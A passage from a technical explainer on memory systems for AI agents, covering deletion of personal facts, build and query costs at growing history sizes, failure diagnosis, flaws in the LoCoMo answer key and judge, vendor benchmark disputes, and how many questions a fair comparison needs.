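| HippoRAG | The passage, its triple and any node that no other note uses | Embeddings of the triple and the removed nodes |
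| GraphRAG | The edge between Tomás and peanuts | Tomás's description and every community report that draws on it |

A BM25 index is the easiest to clean because a program can find exactly which lists contain the note. But many search engines first mark an entry as deleted and remove it from the disk later, so a builder should check when that happens.

Removing an outdated sentence from an embedding index takes more work if the sentence is part of a longer chunk. The program has to cut it from the text and encode the rest again, because the old vector still reflects the deleted sentence. RAW-RAG's windows overlap by 32 tokens, so a sentence near a boundary can affect two vectors.

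With HippoRAG, the program can remove the passage and its triple without rewriting any text. GraphRAG is harder to update because its descriptions and reports can still mention the allergy after N3 is gone, so a model has to rewrite the affected ones from what remains. Summaries and extracted facts in other systems need the same rewriting.

Removing everything about a person is harder still. N1, N3 and N5 name Tomás. N4 doesn't, but its key would if the assistant had added "Tomás's manager" to help keyword search. N1 also contains a fact about Priya, so the program should rewrite it as "Priya joined the Lisbon office" instead of deleting it. Q3 then has no answer, as intended.

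None of the searches in the previous sections is guaranteed to find all these entries. A keyword search for "Tomás" misses notes that spell the name differently or use only "he", and an embedding search returns a fixed number of results even if more exist. A system that has to honor such requests should link each note to the people it concerns when saving it, and store the IDs of the source notes with every fact, summary and description. Adding these links later requires rereading the whole history.

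Automatic forgetting can't replace deletion on request. The graph system in *Selective Forgetting* scores each node on how recently and how often it has been used, its age and its number of edges, then removes the lowest-scoring nodes with all their edges. This cut a graph of 27,021 nodes by 9.8%, and accuracy fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, a drop that could be chance. But the score doesn't reflect whether anyone wants the information deleted. The system might remove Tomás's allergy early because nobody has asked about it, and could keep something he wants deleted because it comes up every week.

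To carry out his request, the program should delete only the edge between Tomás and peanuts, not whole nodes. If two colleagues are allergic to peanuts, deleting the "peanuts" node erases the allergy for both.

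## Cost and accuracy as the history grows

An agent's memory uses compute for every write and query, and disk space for storage. These requirements are negligible for six notes but large for millions of tokens, and systems that use little compute per query often use a lot for writing.

### Writing, storing and asking

Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, measured the costs separately. They gave memory systems five chat histories from LongMemEval, each about 360,000 tokens long, and asked 300 questions. Qwen3-32B wrote the memories and answered the questions on a single graphics processor. The time and energy in the table cover everything from the first write to the last answer.

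| Memory | Correct answers (%) | Time | Energy (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 47.0 | 16 minutes | 582 |
| GraphRAG | 46.0 | 1.8 hours | 2,082 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 44.3 | 44 minutes | 1,339 |
| A-Mem | 42.7 | 11.8 hours | 14,864 |
| Embedding search | 39.8 | 14 minutes | 495 |
| Mem0 | 32.0 | 4.0 hours | 4,878 |

Only eight questions separate the first three systems, and the 4,096-token chunks probably held HippoRAG 2 back, as they did in MemoryAgentBench. The systems differ far more in energy use than in accuracy, mostly because of the energy needed to write memories. For one history, BM25's index took 32 joules to build, HippoRAG 2's graph 99,000 and Mem0's facts about a million, which is nine times what BM25 used on that history for its index and all 60 answers. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) reports the same pattern for medical conversations, where building some memories cost over five times as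 much as plain RAG and query costs were similar. According to *RecMem* (2026), writing can come to account for most of an agent's total model use, because new turns keep arriving.

Slow writing also leaves a memory out of date. When Omri and colleagues started a new session every five seconds, Mem0, A-Mem and three other systems answered from a memory that still lacked at least one earlier session. BM25 took about a millisecond per session and never fell behind. People leave longer gaps than five seconds, but an agent that finishes one subtask and starts the next may not.

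In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao and colleagues fed a single conversation of 1,710 messages, close to a million tokens, into six systems one message at a time. RAW-RAG took 0.33 hours (0.7 seconds per message), MemOS 3.25 hours (7 seconds) and Memora 26.95 hours (57 seconds). They timed only the writing, so the test doesn't show how well RAW-RAG answers from a conversation that long. In a smaller test on MEME, RAW-RAG stored ten histories in 50 seconds, while Mem0 took 4,025 seconds. RAW-RAG was slower at searching, taking 256 seconds for 110 searches compared with 118 for Mem0.

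Storage is the smallest of the three costs. For a million tokens of history, Omri and colleagues measured about 7 MB for embedding search, 12 MB for Mem0 and 62 MB for HippoRAG 2, which keeps separate embeddings for passages, entities and triples. None of the systems deletes anything by default, so storage keeps growing with the history.

The time it takes to answer a question depends mainly on how much text the reader model gets. In Omri and colleagues' runs on all of MemoryAgentBench, Mem0's short facts gave the fastest answers, at 2.2 seconds per question against 7.4 for BM25. But Mem0 took about 4,100 seconds to build its store, so it would need some 800 questions to make up that time. It also answered 27% of questions correctly, against 56% for BM25.

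Giving the reader the full history uses more tokens with every session, which is fine while the history is short. In the nine-week test in *Ground Truth First* (2026), the full history came to between 2,800 and 5,200 tokens, an embedding search gave the reader 677, and no method was clearly the most accurate.

### From 1.7 million to 601 million tokens

The histories in these tests are small enough that almost any search method has a fair chance of succeeding. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang and colleagues kept 500 questions fixed and grew the collection around them in 28 steps, each about 25% larger than the last. The collection contains the fictional company's chat threads, emails and tickets. BM25 beat three graph methods on this collection in an earlier comparison, which used only the smallest step.

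The smallest step has 1,144 documents, including every document needed for an answer, 326 "traps" that cover the right subject but give a wrong version, date or decision, and 99 decoys for questions that have no answer. Each later step only adds background documents, so any fall in the scores comes from the extra text. The same reader model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the answers for every method. Most methods gave it the five best chunks of up to 1,200 tokens. An answer scored the percentage of required facts it contained, or zero if it disagreed with the reference answer.

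One competitor was an agent without an index. It could list a folder, search the files for an exact string and read the first 8,000 characters of a file, using at most 80 model calls per question.

| Tokens in the collection | BM25 | Agent searching files | Embedding search | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 66.2 |
| 8.5 million | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 | 58.6 |
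| 50 million | 61.2 | 58.9 | 40.7 | 50.5 |
| 155 million | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| 601 million | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 | not built |

Every method got worse as the history grew. BM25 kept about two thirds of its original score, embedding search kept half, and the file agent kept 40%. Wang and colleagues place the point where BM25 overtakes the file agent at around 10 million tokens, but that point is uncertain because the two were statistically tied at the smallest size and BM25's lead was at most about four points up to 155 million tokens. The file agent's score dropped sharply only at the full size.

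With the same embedding model, HippoRAG 2 beat embedding search by 5 to 10 points at every history size it completed, so its graph helped. BM25 still scored 14 points higher than HippoRAG 2 at 155 million tokens.

### Why file search breaks down

Grep, a standard command that finds lines containing a given string, is an attractive way to search an agent's memory files because there is nothing to build. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) describes a system that appends every message, tool call and tool result to a plain-text log. When the context window fills up, a summary replaces the older text in it, and the agent can still grep the log for whatever the summary left out.

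Grep works well on short histories. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) gave agents either grep or an embedding search for 116 LongMemEval questions. Grep scored 2 to 23 points higher in all ten combinations of model and agent program. These margins aren't reliable, though. In half of the combinations, the agent started with 15 results from an embedding search even when it was supposed to use only grep. And when Sen and colleagues reran what looks like the same setting, Claude Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code rose from 76.7% to 94.0%, a larger difference than most of those between grep and embedding search. When the program wrote the search results to a file that the agent had to open, embedding search scored higher in five of the ten combinations.

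An agent that searches its memory with grep also uses many tokens per question. In a test on LoCoMo, *LMEB* (2026) found that this method ranked the right memories higher than an embedding search with a reranker did. However, it used an average of 80,300 tokens per single-hop question and 208,600 per multi-hop question, several times the length of a whole LoCoMo conversation.

To find out what goes wrong in large collections, Wang and colleagues kept the agent and its limit of 80 calls but replaced the file tools with a BM25 search and a tool for reading the results. They forced the first search to use the original question, so the agent started with the same five chunks that plain BM25 returns. The next table gives the results on the same 150 questions, with the full collection in the last three columns.

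| Method | Score, 1.7 million tokens | Score, 601 million tokens | Found a needed document (%) | Model calls | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, one search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 1 | 5,800 |
| Agent searching files | 87.1 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 36 | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 78.0 | 6 | 101,000 |

The file agent reads and reasons well enough, but it has trouble finding the documents it needs. When it found at least one of them, it scored 85.9, against 73.8 for plain BM25, although those questions were probably easier.

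Suppose the agent needs to find Tomás's manager and searches the files for "Tomás". With six notes, the search returns three matches, and the agent can read them all. After some years 2,000 files might mention him, and the tool returns at most 30 of them, unranked. The agent can try "Tomás's manager", but it has to guess a string that someone wrote, and every guess uses a model call. BM25 scores all 2,000 files at once and puts those that also contain "manager" near the top. At full size the file agent ran out of calls on 31% of questions. Its scores also fell on the questions it finished, so allowing more calls would not fix everything.

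A better file tool might score higher. With the same model, files and questions, Wang and colleagues' agent program scored 86.3 on the smallest collection and OpenAI's Codex scored 43.9, so a file agent's score depends heavily on the software around the model. But indexes are designed to rank the whole store.

Whether an agent searches a graph better than the graph system's own search depends on the graph. An agent with tools for searching LightRAG's graph scored 22 to 30 points higher than LightRAG's own search at the four collection sizes LightRAG completed, but still lower than the file agent on the same questions. With GraphRAG's graph, the agent did no better than GraphRAG's own search and sometimes did worse. With HippoRAG 2's graph, the agent scored 75.2 on the smallest collection, against 66.7 for HippoRAG 2's own search, but at 50 million tokens it scored 54.2 against 54.8.

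### What the graphs cost to build

BM25 and the file agent used no model tokens before the first question. For the full collection, embedding search processed 659 million tokens with a small embedding model, slightly more than the collection contains because the chunks overlap. LinearRAG also needed no language model. The other three graph systems used a language model to read every chunk.

| System | Tokens to build, smallest collection | Largest collection completed | Tokens to build it | Estimate for 601 million tokens |
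|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 7.5 million | 155 million tokens | 724 million | 2.9 billion |
| GraphRAG | 35.1 million | 10.6 million tokens | 190 million | 7.9 billion |
| LightRAG | 34.6 million | 3.0 million tokens | 73 million | 102 billion |

Wang and colleagues tested each system on increasingly large collections until a build failed or exceeded the computing resources they had set aside. They estimate that, on one model server, the full collection would take HippoRAG 2 about three days, GraphRAG 50 days and LightRAG four years. The LightRAG estimate is very rough because it extrapolates to 200 times the largest size measured.

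In a fit of building cost to a × x^b, where x is the size of the collection, the exponent b was 1.01 for HippoRAG 2 and 0.92 for GraphRAG, so doubling the collection roughly doubles the cost. For LightRAG, b was 1.36, so doubling the collection multiplies the cost by about 2.6. Guo and colleagues designed LightRAG for cheap updates, but it rewrites an entity's description as mentions accumulate, and in a growing history the same few people keep being mentioned.

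Using a smaller model can lower the cost of building memory. In Omri and colleagues' tests, GraphRAG scored 47% to 48% whether a model with 1.7 billion parameters or GPT-4o-mini built the graph. But MIRIX, a memory system that needs correctly formatted tool calls to write to memory, failed completely with the smaller model.

### Does the result hold for an agent's history?

Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate the collection in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, which records a company's work rather than one user's conversations with an assistant. Nearly four fifths of the documents are Slack messages and emails, so the collection is closer to an office assistant's memory than Wikipedia is. The average similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbors was 0.83, both in this collection and in the real files of Onyx, the company behind the benchmark, compared with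 0.69 in a collection of web pages. An agent's store also holds many similar documents, and the traps resemble superseded facts. But the collection lacks long tool output and facts that a user mentions in passing.

A more serious worry is that the questions may favor BM25. Wang and colleagues say the questions contain precise terms to match. However, Sun and colleagues worded 125 of the 500 questions indirectly, with few words from the source, and BM25 was still best or tied for best on these at 50 million tokens. Wang and colleagues also reworded about 150 questions and, in a separate control, gave the reader ten chunks instead of five.

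| Control | Documents | BM25 | Agent searching files | Embedding search | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | 1,144 | 63.9 | 73.3 | 51.8 | |
| Reworded questions | 2,254 | 60.1 | 67.2 | 49.9 | 54.9 |
| Ten chunks | 1,144 | 83.0 | | 70.0 | |
| Ten chunks | 2,254 | 81.9 | | 66.5 | 73.0 |

BM25 stays ahead of embeddings and HippoRAG 2 in both controls, but rewording the questions hurts it. On the smallest collection, it scored 81 on a sample of 150 questions in their original wording. The file agent's lead over BM25 there grew from about 6 points on that sample to 9 on the reworded one, presumably because an agent can try a second word when the first finds nothing. If users have forgotten the original wording, BM25 might therefore not overtake file search until the history is longer than 10 million tokens. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues reworded questions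 only at the two smallest sizes.

The embedding model is the weakest part of the comparison. It has only 0.6 billion parameters, and HippoRAG 2 and LinearRAG also depended on it. On MemoryAgentBench, a stronger embedding model raised the score by 21 points, as much as BM25's lead over embeddings at 601 million tokens. The study also did not test hybrid search or a reranker. It is good evidence that BM25 stays accurate at low cost in a large store, but much weaker evidence that embeddings do not.

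Even here, the file agent led on four kinds of question. At 50 million tokens, it scored 56 to BM25's 27 on questions that require every relevant document, such as a complete list of customers affected by a fault. Five chunks can't hold such a list. The file agent also led on questions about conflicting documents, questions about a whole project and questions that combine distant parts of one document. Repeated BM25 searches are the obvious thing to try on all four, and Wang and colleagues recommend them for questions that need many documents.

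### A budget for one year

An assistant that stores 20,000 tokens a day has 7.3 million after a year. On the smallest collection, HippoRAG 2 used about 4.4 model tokens per token of text to build its graph, and GraphRAG used about 21. At those ratios, building a graph of the year's history would take about 32 million model tokens with HippoRAG 2 and about 150 million with GraphRAG. BM25 needs no model tokens to build its index. The ratios at the largest collection size each graph system completed give similar totals, 34 million and 131 million.

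The next table adds the tokens used to answer ten questions a day, assuming each question uses as many as Wang and colleagues measured in the smallest collection. All figures are estimates, in millions of tokens.

| Method | Building | 3,650 questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Embedding search | 8 (embedding model) | 18 | 26 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 150 | 38 | 188 |
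| Agent searching files | 0 | 825 | 825 |

The file agent would use as many tokens in its first 150 questions as HippoRAG 2 uses to build its index. The file agent's total is probably too low, since its use per question rose from 226,000 tokens at the smallest size to 343,000 at 26 million tokens of text. However, much of that is the same text sent again with every call, which many model providers bill at a discount.

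GraphRAG's total is also somewhat too low because it assumes one build at the end of the year. A real assistant adds notes daily, and GraphRAG would have to rewrite some community reports each time.

The graphs are affordable for one person. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues paid less than $2 for the 12 million tokens used to build a HippoRAG 2 index, with GPT-4o-mini at its discounted batch price. At that rate, a graph of one person's history over a year would cost about $5 with HippoRAG 2 and $25 with GraphRAG. A company with 100,000 users would pay $500,000 with HippoRAG 2 or $2.5 million with GraphRAG, which is harder to justify for a graph that scores below BM25.

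At 20,000 tokens a day, a history takes about 16 months to reach the 10 million tokens where BM25 and file search cross in accuracy, and 82 years to reach 601 million. A personal assistant could therefore rely on grep for its first year without losing accuracy, if the user accepts the cost and the wait. Histories grow much faster for agents that log tool output. The web agents recorded for LongMemEval-V2 produced about 230,000 tokens per run, so they would pass 10 million tokens in fewer than 50 runs.

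## Checking a memory system and finding where it fails

A wrong answer can come from any stage of a memory system, and improving one stage rarely repairs another. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) criticizes earlier evaluations for treating memory systems as black boxes, which hides the stage at fault. To find it, a builder needs a log of the exact text the reader received for each question, its answer and the score, as in the tests in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* The builder can then ask four questions in order:

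1. Is the fact in the store?
2. Did the search return it?
3. Did the search return everything the answer depends on?
4. Did the reader use the current version?

The first "no" shows which stage to fix. Coverage and utilisation separate the first three questions from the fourth across a whole test set.

### Four wrong answers to Q3

The right answer to Q3 ("Which city does Tomás's manager work in now?") is Oslo, and it depends on N1 and N4. Here are four ways to get it wrong.

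| Answer | What the log and the store show | Stage at fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know who his manager is" | The store contains "Priya works in the Oslo office", but nothing links her to Tomás | Writing | Keep the original notes |
| "I don't know who his manager is" | N1 and N4 are in the store, but the search returned ten other notes about Tomás | Search | Fetch more candidates and rerank them, or improve the keys |
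| "Lisbon" | The search returned N1 but not N4 | Search, second step | Search again for "Priya", or follow links |
| "Lisbon" | The search returned both notes | Reading | Show dates, sort by date and give rules for conflicts |

The answers alone can't identify the fault, because each wrong answer has two possible causes.

In the first case, changing the search will not help. If the raw conversations still exist, the builder can rebuild the memory from them.

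In the second case, the builder can request 200 results instead of ten and see where N1 and N4 rank. If they are 14th and 30th, a reranker that reads 50 candidates has a good chance of moving them up. If they are not among the 200, a date filter may have removed them, or the notes may spell the name "Tomas".

In the third case, extra results are less likely to help than a second search for "Priya".

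For the fourth case, the builder can give the reader only N1 and N4 and ask again. If the answer is now "Oslo", the other retrieved text was probably distracting the reader. If it is still "Lisbon", putting the retrieved text in date order may help. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system that normally sorts its results by date scored 7.7 points lower on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions without the sorting. Letting the model reason for longer may not help. When Fan and colleagues turned on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning for 50 LongMemEval questions, its score fell from 84% to 76%, though the drop could be chance.

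Some right answers also need checking. If the search returns N4 without N1, the reader may guess "Oslo" because Priya is the only person in the results who moved. The same system will fail once a second person moves.

### Sorting many failures at once

Reading logs by hand works for a few dozen errors, and a language model can sort larger numbers. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, used a language model this way for a system that stores each fact as a set of possible values with probabilities. The table gives the percentage of LoCoMo questions in each group.

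| Question type | Right | Wrong, with the evidence retrieved | Declined, with the evidence retrieved | Evidence not retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 63 | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| Temporal | 55 | 20 | 19 | 6 |
| Open-domain | 42 | 22 | 0 | 37 |

Better search would help little with the single-hop questions, where the reader model often declined to answer even though it had the evidence. It could help much more with the open-domain questions. The labels are rough, though, since the judge model sorted 42% of the open-domain answers into the "right" group but marked 62.5% of the same answers correct when it graded them.

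Builders should classify their own systems' failures, because the mix of failure types depends on the task. Fan and colleagues classified 200 failures from each of several kinds of agent task. In shopping, 63.5% were state drift and 22.5% were retrieval failures. In travel planning, misunderstanding was the largest group, at 46.5%.

### Requests that don't mention the memory

Suppose an assistant has stored the fact that Tomás has a peanut allergy, and the user says "Book lunch for Tomás on Friday". The assistant should remember the allergy, although the request doesn't mention it. Question-answering benchmarks rarely test this kind of recall.

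Liu and colleagues built 100 such scenarios. In one, a user says while discussing an outage that every public endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) must have a rate limit. Several sessions later, the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint. The agent passes only if it adds the limit without being reminded. In other scenarios, no one states the rule, and the agent has to copy a pattern from earlier work.

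LangMem, which extracts single facts, did best on stated rules. BRIDGE, the researchers' own simple system, stores a note on each stretch of conversation along with the original text, and did best on patterns. Extraction had discarded the form of the examples the agent needed to copy. BRIDGE retrieved the rule in all 20 scenarios the researchers checked, but the model reading it often didn't apply it. Presenting the rule more prominently closed most of the gap to LangMem without changing the store or the search.

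### The LoCoMo audit

A benchmark's answer key and judge can also be wrong. penfieldlabs checked LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers and found that 99 were wrong. One names a "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and a caption describes a red sports car. The car's model name appears only in the search string used to find the photo, and no memory system reads that field. Another answer gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday". In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

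The audit also tested the judge, GPT-4o-mini. For each question, penfieldlabs generated a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic, and the judge accepted 62.81% of these answers. It rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two thirds of vague answers that contained none of the requested details.

A judge that accepts vague answers rewards systems that answer vaguely when the search fails. Suppose one system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and gives vague answers to the other 60. If the judge accepts 63% of the vague answers, the first system scores 60 and the second scores about 78.

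penfieldlabs concludes that score differences smaller than 63 points can't be interpreted. That is too strong, because 63% is the pass rate for deliberately vague answers, not the error in a system's score. If two systems fail in similar ways, a lenient judge shrinks the gap between them but doesn't usually reverse it. Penfield, which published the audit, also works on a memory project of its own. It has released the full list of errors and its scripts, so other people can check the result.

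### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

Companies that sell memory systems advertise their LoCoMo scores, and two of them have publicly argued over the results. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) compared their product with several others and reported scores of 66.9% for Mem0, 68.4% for its graph version and 66.0% for Zep.

According to Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep's correct score was 75.14%, and Mem0's developers had set Zep up wrongly by giving both speakers the user role and putting dates in the message text instead of Zep's date field. The shared role probably made Zep treat the two people as one. Zep later corrected the article because it had miscalculated its score. *LoCoMo*, a page from the rival product Hebb Mind, reports that Mem0 in turn accused Zep of misconfiguring Mem0.

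Mem0's developers had also tested GPT-4o-mini with the full conversation and no memory system. It scored 72.9%, higher than either version of Mem0.

The advertised scores have risen since. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* lists 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0, while Mem0 reports 92.5% for itself and marks Zep's 94.7% as "claimed". Errors in the answer key limit a fully correct system to about 93.6%. Zep's figure is above this limit, as is RAW-RAG's 94.55% in one setting. A score above the limit means that the judge accepted answers that differ from the key, or that the system made the same mistakes as the key.

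### One system, several scores

Bao and colleagues collected LoCoMo scores from the developers of four memory systems, who each tested their own system against others. All the tests used GPT-4o-mini as the reader.

| System tested | Mem0's developers | Nemori's developers | RecMem's developers | EverMemOS's developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 66.9 | 61.3 | 58.6 | 61.0 |
| Zep | 66.0 | 58.5 | | 81.1 |
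| Plain RAG | 61.0 | 30.2 | 49.7 | |
| Full history | 72.9 | 72.3 | | |

The full history scored almost the same in both papers that tested it, so their readers and judges were probably similar. Scores for Zep and plain RAG varied much more, which suggests that the setup of each system caused most of the difference. Even the 66.9% for Mem0 is uncertain, because Bao and colleagues got 62.1% when they weighted the published scores for each question type by the number of questions.

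Plain RAG was often tested with settings that put it at a disadvantage. For their baselines, Mem0's developers retrieved at most two chunks, Memora's developers retrieved three, and the developers of Memobase, another memory product, retrieved a single chunk of 500 tokens. Searches with settings like these will often miss one of the two notes that Q3 needs.

The scoring method matters as much. Singh scored one set of LoCoMo answers with both an LLM judge and F1. Averaged over the question types, the LLM judge score was 59.97 and the F1 score was 32.45.

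An LLM judge's scores also depend on its instructions. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded answers from six memory systems with three sets of judge instructions. Nemori scored 60.2% with one set and 78.1% with another. The six systems ranked in nearly the same order each time, so Jiang and colleagues consider LLM judges more reliable than F1. But the top two, Nemori and MAGMA, swapped places, each ranking first under its own developers' instructions. Jiang and two co-authors also developed MAGMA.

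Jiang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen-2.5-3B, a much smaller model, for both writing memories and answering. Nemori's score fell from 78.1% to 44.7%, and the share of its memory operations with badly formatted output rose from 18% to 30%. They call this a silent failure because the agent can still converse well while its memory gets worse. But the program could repair the errors they counted, so it isn't clear how much information the system lost.

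### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a system answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, or 80%. The standard error, which measures how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.018

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

Suppose a second system gets 415 right, or 83%. If the two systems had answered different sets of 500 questions, the interval for the gap would be 3.0 ± 4.8 points, and the second system might well be worse.

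Using the same questions for both makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions on which the systems differ affect the gap. If the second system alone was right on 40 questions and the first alone on 25, the standard error of the gap is

√(40 + 25 − 15² / 500) / 500 = 0.016

The interval is then 3.0 ± 3.1 points, which still just includes zero.

The next table gives the approximate number of questions needed to detect a real gap between two systems four times out of five. It assumes that the weaker system scores 80% and that exactly one of the two is right on 13% of the questions, as in this example.

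| Real gap | Different questions for each system | Same questions for both |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6,000 | 2,500 |
| 3 points | 2,600 | 1,100 |
| 5 points | 900 | 400 |
| 10 points | 200 | 100 |

LongMemEval's 500 questions are enough to detect a 5-point gap between systems, but usually not a gap of 2 or 3 points. Comparisons on a single question type are much less precise. For the 78 knowledge-update questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. According to Penfield's *Proposal*, 56% of the comparisons between systems on single question types are indistinguishable from noise.

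LoCoMo has 1,540 questions but only ten conversations. If a system stores one conversation badly, it may fail on many of that conversation's 150 or so questions, so the results on those questions are not independent. On MEME, Bao and colleagues account for this by resampling whole histories. They draw 100 histories at random, allowing repeats, recompute the gap between two systems, and do this 20,000 times. They take the middle 95% of the resulting gaps as the confidence interval. On LoCoMo's ten conversations, this method would give a rough interval at best.

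Repeating a run on the same questions measures the variation between runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Zep's "75.14% +/- 0.17" probably shows only the variation between runs, because the choice of 1,540 questions alone would give an interval of about 2 points either way.

### What a fair test includes

| Include | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The full history as a baseline, where it fits | A memory system looks useful although the reader does better without it |
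| BM25, and embedding search with a reranker | A complex system beats only a badly configured search |
| The same reader and token budget for every system | A better reader or a longer prompt looks like better memory |
| Questions with no answer | A system that always guesses goes unpunished |
| Questions about changed facts | A system that returns old values looks accurate |
| Histories longer than the context window | The test doesn't show whether the system works when the reader can't see everything |
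| Cost of writing, searching and answering | A small gain hides hours of processing |

The budget should limit tokens instead of the number of results. The plain searches also need reasonable settings, such as chunks of about 256 tokens and 10 to 15 results after reranking.

A test should mix unanswerable questions with answerable ones, because a system with an empty store would get every unanswerable question right by answering "I don't know". MEME applies a similar check to changed and deleted facts, giving a system credit for its answer after the change only if it also answered correctly before.

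Jiang and colleagues suggest reporting the memory system's score minus the score of the same reader with the full history. By this measure, Mem0's graph version scored 4.5 points below the full history in its developers' own test. They also warn that the histories in LoCoMo and even LongMemEval-S fit in current context windows. But a model may use a long text poorly even when it fits. On LongMemEval-S, GPT-4.1-mini scored 22 points higher with RAW-RAG than with the full history. Short benchmarks can therefore show a benefit from retrieval, but not how a memory system performs after a year of use.

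A good benchmark can also fail to show which of two good systems is better. Liu and colleagues' BRIDGE came within 1.4 points of EmergenceMem on LongMemEval-S, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Liu and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can't distinguish simple memory systems from complex ones. With only 500 questions, though, the intervals could overlap even if the systems really differed by a few points.

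When systems are this close, the time they take can decide between them. Jiang and colleagues measured about 32 seconds per question for MemoryOS, nearly all of it spent searching, compared with 1.7 seconds when using the full history. A-Mem answered in 1.2 seconds but took 15 hours to build its store.
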